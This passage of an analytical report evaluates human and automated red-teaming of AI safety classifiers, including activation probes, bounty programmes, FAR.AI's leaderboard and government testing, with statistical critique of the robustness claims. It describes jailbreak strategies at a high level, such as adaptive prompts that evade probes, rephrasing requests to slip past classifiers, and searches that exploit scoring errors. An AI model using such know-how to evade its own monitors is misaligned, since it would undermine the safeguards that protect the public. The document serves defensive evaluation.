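LADE flagged 24 of the 50 adaptive prompts, and its detection rate averaged 42% across four models. Lee and colleagues conclude that LADE is "not fully robust". The sample is small, and the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 35% to 61% for LADE and 13% to 35% for WildGuard. The four external classifiers did far worse than on the original attack. Llama Guard 3 had a perfect score on the original attack but caught only one of the 50 adaptive prompts.

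Lee and colleagues attribute LADE's advantage to its use of the main model's output. To evade it, the attacker has to change the probabilities for the first token and still get a harmful answer from the same model. An external classifier has separate weights, so evading it interferes less with getting a harmful answer. If this explanation is right, it should apply to probes too.

The experiment does not test that explanation directly, because it counts flags rather than harmful answers. Some of the 26 prompts that evaded LADE may have produced nothing useful, as may some that evaded the other classifiers, so the gap in real harmful help could be larger or smaller than the table suggests. LADE also had a higher false-positive rate than WildGuard, flagging 6.8% of XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, compared with WildGuard's 0.8%. Flagging more of these requests may have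 made LADE harder to evade.

Another of the team's experiments shows why harmless requests in the same format are needed. The team added a fixed instruction from a known type of attack to every request in three collections of harmful requests. On Llama-3-8B, LADE caught 96.2%, 87.7% and 97.1% of the requests without the instruction, and all of them with it. LADE may have been reacting to the instruction itself, or the increase may have come from changes the team made to LADE's settings for this experiment. The team tested only harmful requests, so the experiment does not show whether LADE would also flag a harmless request with the same instruction.

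### What automated tests can miss

An automated search can raise its score by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. In early runs of the Gemini study, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The test counted a missing answer as a successful attack, so the search favoured those prompts. Kramár and colleagues changed the rule to count a missing answer as a failure. They found that such surprises were common, and they recommend starting with small runs and tracking measures that the search does not optimise.

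Errors by an automated judge can have a similar effect. Suppose a program makes 10,000 attempts, of which 50 obtain harmful help undetected, and the judge mistakes 1% of the other 9,950 for successes. The test would record about 150 successes, two-thirds of them false. A person would have to read the recorded successes to discover this.

Errors by the judge may have affected the watermarking results. Aremu and colleagues used a GPT model to decide which answers were harmful, and they suspect that the prompts which evade several keys produce answers with a weak watermark under any key. Some of those answers may instead have been harmless and mislabelled as harmful. If so, every version of the monitor correctly left them unflagged, and the true evasion rate is lower than reported.

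Faulty evaluation code can also undermine a result that looks very strong. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported that a probe on the first few tokens of the answer reduced one type of attack to no successes in 40 attempts on each of seven models. In a later note, Mitra says that the paper's empirical results "are not supported" because of errors in the evaluation code. Getting the same result on all seven models had not revealed these errors. Testers can look for such errors by running the same code on attacks that should certainly succeed, for instance with the monitor switched off, and checking that it counts them as successes.

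An automated search covers only the kinds of attack its designers gave it, even if it is scored correctly. The watermarking and LADE experiments each adapted one existing attack method to the monitor, mostly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and neither tested a cascade like Anthropic's.

These tests also count successes on separate requests, which is a poor measure of progress towards a universal jailbreak. A program might get 40 of 100 requests past a monitor using 40 unrelated prompts that each work on only one request. Another program might get only five requests past, but with prompts that share a pattern a person could recognise and extend to most of the other requests.

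## Human red-teaming campaigns and their results

Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report four human red-teaming campaigns against Anthropic's classifiers, of which only the last tested a system with a probe. Red-teamers found one serious attack on that system, fewer than on any of the others, but they sent it the fewest queries.

### The first bounty programme

The method comes from Sharma and colleagues, whose system used two external classifiers and no probe. They recruited through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, mostly based on written answers that Claude 3 Opus had scored for effort, skill and ethics. They counted 183 people as active, meaning each had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked at least three of them.

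Participants knew the system's architecture. They had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and their payment rose with the number of questions answered. For most of the programme, they could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. Someone trying to misuse the model in the real world could not do this.

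HackerOne received 113 reports, and the team excluded 28 as invalid, off-topic or superseded. None of the remaining 85 answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six at that level. At full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

Under the 2026 study's looser wording of a universal jailbreak, at least nine of these reports would count at half detail.

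Sharma and colleagues argue that the shortfall still matters because a long technical project needs many answers. The best participant's rate of detailed answers was 60%. An attacker with that chance at each of ten independent steps would have about a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of getting detailed answers at all ten. The team presents its own version of this model only as an illustration. Real steps vary in difficulty, as the ten questions did. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest.

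The system also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so Anthropic could not have deployed it in that form. The result shows that people had trouble defeating a very strict system, but a provider needs to know how well a deployable one resists attack.

The figure for total effort is rough. The team divided time into intervals of length d, counted the intervals in which each participant sent at least one query, and calculated

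estimated hours = d × number of active intervals

They chose d so that the estimates matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. This gave 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000" hours in the paper's abstract is the bottom of that range. The team warns that participants may have overstated their hours, which would inflate the whole range.

Afterwards the team ran a random 10% of the red-teamers' queries against versions of the system with some parts removed. About 16% obtained harmful answers from a model without safety training and 14% from a model with it. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many participants had changed the meaning of the question to get past the classifiers. The comparison separates the contributions of the parts, but it can't show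 how people would have attacked a system with fewer of them, because participants wrote these queries against the full system. Cunningham and colleagues report no such breakdown for the campaign against the system with a probe.

### Grading answers against an unguarded model

Both studies grade answers with a rubric for each question. A model without safety training first answers the question several times, and a language model lists the key details in each answer. It then merges the lists, keeping details that recur and dropping safety advice and general laboratory knowledge. To grade a red-teamer's result, another model counts how many items on the final list the answer contains. If r is that count and r̄ is the average count for the unguarded answers, the answer passes when

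r ≥ 0.5 × r̄

Suppose a rubric has 20 items and the unguarded answers contain 16 of them on average. An answer with eight items passes.

This is an imperfect measure of harm. Each item counts equally, and an answer can mention many of them without giving instructions that would work. Sharma and colleagues read the best-scoring reports and found that most had exploited the grading. Long answers about related but harmless processes mentioned enough items to pass without answering the original question. They concluded that participants had attacked the weakest part of the setup, the evaluation.

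A rubric can also give too low a score to an answer that describes a workable method, if the unguarded model never mentioned that method. A count of successful attacks may therefore include some that produced useless answers and omit some that produced workable ones.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's report, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total, across more than 300,000 chats.

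Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and they shared $55,000. Anthropic judged one of their strategies universal. It judged another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and make substantial changes for some of the other questions. The other two participants answered every question, but not with one general strategy.

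If Anthropic had ended the demonstration after five days, it would have reported no universal jailbreaks. The prizes, which Anthropic announced only on the third day, may have contributed to the late successes.

Participants had two advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader immediately showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a provider facing real attacks could update its classifiers or investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them. The grader also mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, although Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of all results.

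The bounty programme and the demonstration involved similar amounts of effort but had different outcomes. They used different questions, feedback and participants, and Anthropic had been working to reduce the first system's refusals, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of these factors. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, its summary of the 2026 study, says that a bug bounty programme produced the one universal jailbreak against the first generation, but the 2025 report says it came from the public demonstration.

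### The protocol in the 2026 study

Anthropic later ran further bounty programmes by invitation. One, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its first participants came from the earlier programme, and in late May 2025 participants moved on to Claude Opus 4. The first two systems in the 2026 study guarded these models, so the announcement probably describes two of that study's campaigns.

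Cunningham and colleagues gave participants eight target questions and API access to the guarded model. Participants submitted their attacks and estimated how long they had spent developing them. The team calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the guarded model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the unguarded model's rubric score. An attack that does this for all eight meets the study's stricter test for a universal jailbreak.

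A strategy can fail the stricter test and still give someone most of the help they wanted. If a strategy had an independent 80% chance of answering each question, a single run through all eight would answer at least six about 80% of the time, but all eight only about 17% of the time. Red-teamers can retry the questions that fail, so the real gap is probably smaller.

For the last two campaigns, the team raised the maximum bounty to $35,000 and replaced four of the eight questions. Participants received the old questions and their rubrics to practise on. Each answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail now multiplied the payment by 1.05. The team also paid more for universal attacks and less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Instead of using API credits, participants now had free access to the guarded model under a special name.

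Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), an ongoing programme of this kind, offers up to $35,000 and covers only biological questions. Participants attack the classifiers in use on the company's most advanced model, so the target changes whenever Anthropic updates the classifiers or the model. They sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers the questions, details of the classifiers and any jailbreaks, including those Anthropic has fixed. This keeps working attacks from people who would misuse them, but makes it hard for outsiders to check Anthropic's grading or counts.

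### Results for the four systems

The campaigns differed in size, so Cunningham and colleagues mainly compare them by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. They count queries only from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were using the free access for something other than red-teaming.

The rates in the table come from the study. The 95% intervals are new calculations from the study's counts, and the next part explains the method.

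| System | Model guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval for the rate | Answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 4 |
| One external exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 1 |
| Small external classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | None reported |
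| Probe, then probe and external classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | None |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system with a probe. No attack got it to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The claim about the two-stage system without a probe is weaker, because it rules out only attacks that got answers to every question in detail similar to the unguarded model's.

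Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the one attack on the probe system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery on any other system. This comparison favours the system with the fewest discoveries. If discovery times on two equally strong systems followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, a single discovery on one would take 30 hours on average, while the quickest of 13 discoveries on the other would take about 2.3 hours (30/13).

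The probe system compares poorly on average discovery time. Its one successful attack took 30 hours to find, compared with an average of 33 hours for the two-stage system without a probe and 100 hours for the one universal attack on the single exchange classifier. All of these times are self-reported and exclude people who failed. The 30 hours are less than 2% of the time people spent attacking the probe system.

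### How much the counts can support

The intervals treat the number of vulnerabilities as a Poisson variable, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. If μ is the expected number in a campaign, the probability of finding exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

An exact 95% interval for μ excludes values that would make the observed count surprisingly high or low. Red-teamers found one vulnerability in the probe system. If μ were 0.0253, the probability of finding at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.0253), or 2.5%. If μ were 5.57, the probability of finding no more than one would be (1 + 5.57) × e^(−5.57), also 2.5%. Dividing both limits by 198, the number of queries in thousands, gives the range of 0.0001 to 0.028 in the table.

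The interval for the oldest system runs from 0.010 to 0.032, so the two intervals overlap heavily. This does not rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison is more informative.

The two campaigns produced 14 vulnerabilities in 893,000 queries. If both systems had the same true rate, each vulnerability would have a 198/893 chance, or about 22%, of belonging to the probe system. The probability that no more than one of the 14 would belong to it is

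0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15

This one-sided p-value means that a gap at least this favourable to the probe system would arise by chance about 15% of the time if the two systems were equally vulnerable. Researchers usually require less than 5%.

The oldest system's observed rate was 3.7 times the probe system's. But the exact 95% interval for the ratio of the probe system's rate to the oldest system's runs from 0.006 to 1.8, so the probe system might be more than a hundred times as resistant as the oldest, or considerably less resistant.

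The two-stage system without a probe is a better comparison for judging what the probe contributed, because its campaign used the same revised terms. Red-teamers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries to the probe system and five in 569,000 to the system without a probe. The same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.51 for these counts, so they provide no real evidence that the probe system is stronger.

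The results give more support to the general approach of judging the answer together with the request. The three newer systems all do this, and together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest system (one-sided p ≈ 0.045). This evidence is modest, especially because the systems were grouped this way after the results were known. The exchange classifier alone does not differ clearly from the oldest system (p ≈ 0.25), although Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that it had 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt (2.1 times according to the published counts).

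A larger campaign could have given stronger evidence of a difference between the probe system and the oldest system. If red-teamers had sent the probe system 695,000 queries and found four vulnerabilities, close to the number its observed rate predicts, the p-value for that comparison would have been about 0.025.

### Why queries are not independent trials

These calculations assume that every query has the same small chance of revealing a vulnerability, regardless of earlier queries. But red-teamers learn from each refusal and may spend days refining one idea, so a query from someone with a half-working strategy is far more likely to reveal a vulnerability than a newcomer's first attempt.

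Discoveries can also cluster, because someone who finds a weakness may report several variations on it. The study does not report how many people or distinct ideas produced the 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest system. If they came from only five separate discoveries, comparing one discovery with five would give a p-value of about 0.60 instead of 0.15. Such clustering would make the Poisson intervals in the table too narrow.

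The number of queries is a poor measure of effort. The probe system received about 114 queries per estimated hour, or one every 32 seconds, which suggests that scripts sent many of them. A script can send thousands of queries that differ only slightly. If participants relied more on scripts in one campaign than in another, its discovery rate would fall even if the classifiers were no better.

The rule for counting queries also makes the total depend on the classifier under test. A skilled attacker who quickly found a way to avoid most refusals could fall below the 5% limit, and all of that person's queries would be dropped from the total. Other things equal, the rule would exclude more genuine red-teamers when a system refused less often.

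Hours would be a more natural measure, but they are hard to count accurately. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the 1,736 hours by counting active five-minute intervals in the API logs, which misses offline planning and can include time when a script was running unattended. They do not give comparable totals for the other three campaigns, so readers cannot calculate a discovery rate per hour for all four systems.

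### Differences between the campaigns

Even with much larger counts, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the probe, because the four systems guarded three different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because Sharma and colleagues had found that classifiers were the main source of resistance. The earlier results support that view for safety training, which lowered the success rate only from 16% to 14%.

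The argument is weaker for a system with a probe, because a new guarded model also needs a new probe. The guarded model also affects the attacks. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger Claude models lost less accuracy when jailbroken, which would make it easier for red-teamers to get answers detailed enough to pass the rubric.

The new questions and payments could have raised or lowered the counts. Higher bounties, practice questions and visible rubrics should have helped red-teamers find and submit good attacks. But the team also cut the reward for less universal attacks, so a participant whose attack worked on six questions had more reason to keep working on it than to submit it, and it would not count as a high-risk vulnerability until it was submitted.

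The later systems were probably at a disadvantage because some participants had taken part in earlier programmes and knew which approaches had nearly worked. If the probe system held up as well as its predecessors against better-prepared people, the raw counts would understate its strength. The study does not report how many participants returned, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The probe system refused 0.050% of production traffic, compared with 0.036% for the two-stage system without a probe, so any advantage it had could come partly from a stricter threshold. Strictness is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because the oldest system refused the most traffic (0.073%) and still had the highest discovery rate.

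No campaign tested the final system with its probe removed. Compared with the earlier two-stage design, the final system replaced a small language model with a probe, counted the probe's score toward the final decision, and guarded a different model. Any of these changes could explain a better result. Cunningham and colleagues do not say whether the one successful attack kept the probe's score below the escalation threshold or reached the external classifier and passed there. The probe would have failed as a first stage only if its score stayed below the threshold.

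Anthropic says in its summary that internal probes are harder to fool because a model's representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. That may be true, but the red-teaming does not test it, because participants attacked a combination of classifiers. The combination could have resisted them even if the probe were the easier part to fool.

### Universal jailbreaks from outside the programme

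The bounty campaign against the two-stage system without a probe produced no attack that got the system to answer every question in full detail. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Universal jailbreaks existed for the two-stage system even though it had faced 569,000 bounty queries, nearly three times as many as the probe system. Red-teamers' failure to find one in the probe system is therefore weak evidence that none exist. This comparison is probably the study's most useful evidence about how to interpret a campaign that finds nothing.

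Four attacks got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, and none got the probe system to do so. If the two systems were equally vulnerable to such attacks, all four would fall in the oldest system's campaign with probability (695/893)^4, or about 37%.

Anthropic says in its summary that the new system has had "no universal jailbreak yet discovered", but does not mention the experts' success against the previous system. The statement described the campaign's results at the time of publication. Since then, the strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested has got nearly all of their harmful prompts past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier. They used different questions and a different measure of success, so their figures can't be converted into a discovery rate, but they show that a determined team could do much better than the bounty participants had.

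### Human and automated attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that human red-teamers defeated published defences more reliably than automated attacks did. In more recent results from Anthropic, automated attackers did better than humans.

Two 2026 reports compare human red-teamers with Anvil, a system based on Claude that looks for weaknesses in safeguards without human direction. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report on Anthropic's announcement, describes a bounty programme for a biology classifier as the human baseline. Participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than people had in 23 of 24 test combinations and matched them in the other. Radar Digital's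 *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that Anvil took no more than 48 hours.

Anvil also got past the safeguards in 24 combinations of cybersecurity task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. 智东西 reports that in a test of whether a model would leak its reasoning, Anvil found the first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200.

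These are the company's own results, and they compare a new tool with one set of human campaigns. How fair the comparison is depends largely on whether Anvil and the human participants had the same access. A program that runs inside the company could in principle receive classifier scores after every attempt, whereas a bounty participant sees only whether the system blocked an answer. Anvil might also have benefited from what earlier red-teamers discovered. The human participants spent 430 hours, only about a quarter of the time people spent on the probe system in the 2026 study, so a longer human campaign might have narrowed the gap.

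If these results hold up under equal conditions, a clean result from a bounty programme is weaker evidence of robustness. In the biology test, 430 hours of human work made the classifier look much more robust than two days of automated search did. The experts who defeated the two-stage system had also combined their own skill with automated tools. The single vulnerability found in the probe system is therefore best understood as a minimum, since attackers with better tools might have found more than bounty participants did in 1,736 hours.

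## Evidence from deployment and outside testing

A bounty programme tests a safeguard against people whom the developer recruited and paid. Real traffic shows how often the safeguard interrupts ordinary users, and outside organisations can try attacks that the developer did not choose. Data from real traffic and outside tests now exist for systems that use probes, but neither has isolated the probe's contribution.

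### Which developers use probes

Anthropic built its probe cascade to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. The selected probe had a false-positive rate of 0.7% in a test on coding prompts. That rate would mean about 70,000 flags in ten million harmless requests, but the rate on real traffic could be much lower because the test used coding prompts.

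OpenAI has used a related design. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 begin with a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a more compute-intensive classifier then assesses it. Their paper does not describe the fast classifier as a probe. To get past a topic filter, an attacker has to disguise the whole subject, which is probably harder than making a harmful request look harmless. The drawback is that the second classifier must also process every ordinary biology question.

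It is less clear what guards the newest models. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has separate classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic calls them "smaller automated AI systems" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but does not say there or in its later posts about these safeguards whether any of the classifiers reads activations.

### A month of real traffic

In a shadow deployment, a system scores real traffic but does not act on the scores, so developers can see what it would have flagged. Cunningham and colleagues ran their probe cascade this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

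Of ten million queries, the probe would pass 9,450,000 without a further check and escalate 550,000. The combined score of the probe and the external classifier would then clear about 545,000 of those and flag 5,000. If the probe blocked everything it escalated, users would get 110 times as many refusals.

The table takes the refusal rates that Cunningham and colleagues give for five systems and converts them into counts. The first row uses the rate they quote from the 2025 study by Sharma and colleagues.

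| System | Refusal rate | Refusals per ten million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers in the 2025 study | 0.38% | 38,000 |
| Separate input and output classifiers, 2026 version | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| One external exchange classifier | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Small external classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Probe, then probe and external classifier together | 0.050% | 5,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the drop in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%. Anthropic had already achieved all of that drop before it added the probe, and the system without a probe refused somewhat less than the one with it. The probe clearly reduced the amount of computation needed. Small differences in the table may not mean much because, according to an appendix, the rates for the last four systems come from the first week after each deployment, and so from different periods.

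The 0.05% rate is an average over all queries. If flags fell at random, someone who sent 1,000 queries would have about a 39% chance of at least one refusal. In practice, flags probably fall mostly on people who work in a few subjects. If, for illustration, 1% of queries concerned the life sciences and drew nearly all the flags, about 5% of those queries would be flagged. The probe in the 2026 study did flag more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

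### Why a flag rate does not measure missed attacks

Let h be the share of traffic that is harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate. Then

flag rate = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f

Because h is tiny, m has almost no effect on the flag rate. Suppose 100 of ten million queries were harmful and the system flagged 4,900 harmless ones. It would flag 5,000 queries (0.050%) if it caught every attack and 4,900 (0.049%) if it missed them all. Both round to 0.05%. The flag rate therefore gives a rough ceiling on the false-positive rate but almost no information about the miss rate, which Cunningham and colleagues do not report for production traffic.

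Flag rates also depend on what the developer chooses to block. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company also launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the system then passed about 85% fewer biology queries to a less capable model. Flag rates can change this much without any change in how well the classifier resists attack.

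A shadow deployment also doesn't test a system against attackers who are adapting to it. Any attacks in the December traffic were aimed at the safeguards that were live at the time. Even if someone had found and labelled all of those attacks, the shadow system's miss rate would have been another result from a fixed set of attacks.

To find missed attacks, developers have to look at traffic that the live classifiers did not flag. Anthropic plans for this in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons misuse, which pair real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones that search for jailbreaks. Developers can also review a random sample. If the live system had missed 40 attacks in ten million queries, a random 5% of the traffic, or about 500,000 queries, would contain two of them on average, with an 87% chance of at least one. The reviewer would still have to recognise an attack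 that the live system had missed. Reviewing more of the queries that scored just below the threshold would take less work, but it would miss attacks that the probe scores as clearly harmless, which are the ones that matter most.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit in Berkeley, tested the safeguards of several companies' models in June and July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) started from 67 attack components, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, and another 500 assembled by one experienced red-teamer. Attacks that change in response to the target's answers cost too much to run at this scale, so the researchers left them out, and the leaderboard is a fixed test.

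The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then on 24 others, and continued only if it succeeded on at least half of the requests each time. Automated graders checked whether each answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough harmful detail.

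| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |

The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The costs apply to random search by someone who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for ranking the models than for estimating what an attacker would pay. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), wrongly describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain. In the technical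 report, $58 is the cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and even the expert had no attack on Grok 4.5 that was universal in biology.

FAR.AI's standard for "universal" is closer to Anthropic's standard for a high-risk vulnerability (six questions out of eight) than to Anthropic's stricter standard for a universal jailbreak.

### How much the zeros establish

If none of 1,000 random combinations is a universal jailbreak, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations are. There could still be up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. An attacker would need luck or skill to find one, and skill was apparently not enough in the 500 expert-guided attempts.

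The graders made the bar higher than it looks. When people labelled 600 of the answers, Timm and colleagues found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures. If t is an attack's true success rate and these errors are the same for every attack, its recorded rate is

0.764t + 0.023(1 − t)

An attack must get real help with about 98% of the requests (t) for the recorded rate to reach 75%. In biology, where the graders missed 33%, even an attack that always worked would typically be recorded below 75%. The errors are probably not spread evenly, since the graders recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted but argue that this does not affect the comparison between models. That seems right for a gap between zero and several hundred. But an attack that got real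 help with 85% of the requests could easily have gone unrecorded on any of the models.

The leaderboard's counts also exclude harmless requests, so overblocking can improve the results. When FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology queries, which partly explains why FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreaks. The August update allowed many more of these queries, and the July result does not cover the new classifier.

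An automated campaign covering a broader range of harms than the leaderboard led Franco (2026) to conclude that sustained attacks can still reliably break both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

### Why the leaderboard cannot credit or blame a probe

FAR.AI sent its attacks through each company's ordinary API and graded the answers, so a refusal could have come from the model's own training, a probe, an external classifier or some combination. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. This is plausible, but they did not test any model with a layer removed. They also recommend activation monitors, but they cite the 2026 study by Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the recommendation is not additional evidence that probes work.

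Google uses probes in Gemini, and FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that total doesn't show whether probes missed those attacks. Google's published work on the probes concerns cyberattacks, while FAR.AI's total covers five domains. In that work, Google doesn't make clear whether the version FAR.AI tested has a probe, or what happens when a probe flags a request. If a flag only led to a later review of the account, the user would still get the full answer, and FAR.AI would correctly count the attack as a success even though the probe had detected it.

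The same uncertainty applies to the models that did well. Outsiders can compare whole products, but unless they know which safeguards were running and which stopped each attack, they cannot tell whether a developer who copied one component would get a similar result.

### Testing by government institutes

Government testers have had some of the access that FAR.AI lacked. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) prototypes of its classifiers before launch, versions of the models with no safeguards, details of the safeguards' architecture and lists of known weaknesses. Unlike bounty participants, the testers could also see the classifiers' scores directly.

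With this access, the institutes found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one of them, because it judged that fixing only that attack would leave the underlying weakness in place. The testers also built an automated system that improved a weaker jailbreak until it was universal. An ordinary user without such access could probably do less. For the same reason, a failure to break a system under these conditions would be much better evidence of robustness than a bounty programme in which nobody succeeded.

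No such result is public for the probe cascade. The 2025 post names Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as examples of the models involved, and it predates the December shadow deployment. Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for red-teaming "various versions" of their system, but do not report which versions or what each group found.

More general findings from government and outside testers suggest that frontier models have become harder to jailbreak but are still vulnerable. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best-protected models now require longer and more sophisticated attacks for some kinds of request, though vulnerabilities remain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that his team, which has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic, jailbroke every frontier model it tested, although this had become much harder.

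The public evidence on Fable 5 comes mostly from Anthropic. Shortly after the launch, Amazon researchers reported a narrow way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same tasks, but it still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure applies to an attack the classifier was trained to stop, and new attacks may succeed more often. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". It does not report the number of attempts, hours or successes, so readers cannot compare that judgement with the bounty results or with FAR.AI's.

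Developers and outsiders can also disagree about what counts as a bypass. SecurityWeek reports that a hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic denied that the published material showed a jailbreak of its safety systems. At the end of June, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which also depends on what counts as one.

Outside testers may be gaining access in the US while losing it in the UK. Anthropic has promised the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and says it will provide staff to help with the testing. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test the company's latest model before its release in September 2026. AISI can still look for weaknesses, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

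## What human red-teaming should include before deployment

No published red-teaming campaign shows how well a probe withstands people who set out specifically to defeat it. Developers could test this, largely by combining practices that Anthropic, FAR.AI and government institutes have already used separately, but it is harder to decide how much testing is enough.

### The whole system, as users will get it

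Cunningham and colleagues found during development and red-teaming that bugs in the software around a classifier can work as jailbreaks. They concluded that end-to-end tests are essential because a coding error or a wrong setting can make even a perfect classifier useless. Red-teamers should therefore attack the software that will serve users, including the code that combines the scores and cuts off answers.

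*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends assessing safeguards for each major deployment configuration, since they can differ between platforms and types of customer. Probes give another reason to do this. If one platform runs the model at lower numerical precision to save compute, the activations will differ slightly, and scores close to the threshold could cross it. To catch this without repeating the whole campaign on every platform, the developer can send the same stored prompts through each one, compare the probe's scores, and ask people to investigate any differences.

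Developers also have to decide whether to ban red-teamers during the test. Anthropic's red-teamers sent the probe system about 198,000 queries, and a provider might ban ordinary users who kept triggering the classifiers. With bans, the test measures how well the provider spots persistent attackers as well as how well the classifiers work. A test without bans is the safer guide to how much the probe can withstand, since a banned user may be able to open another account.

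### Attacks on the probe

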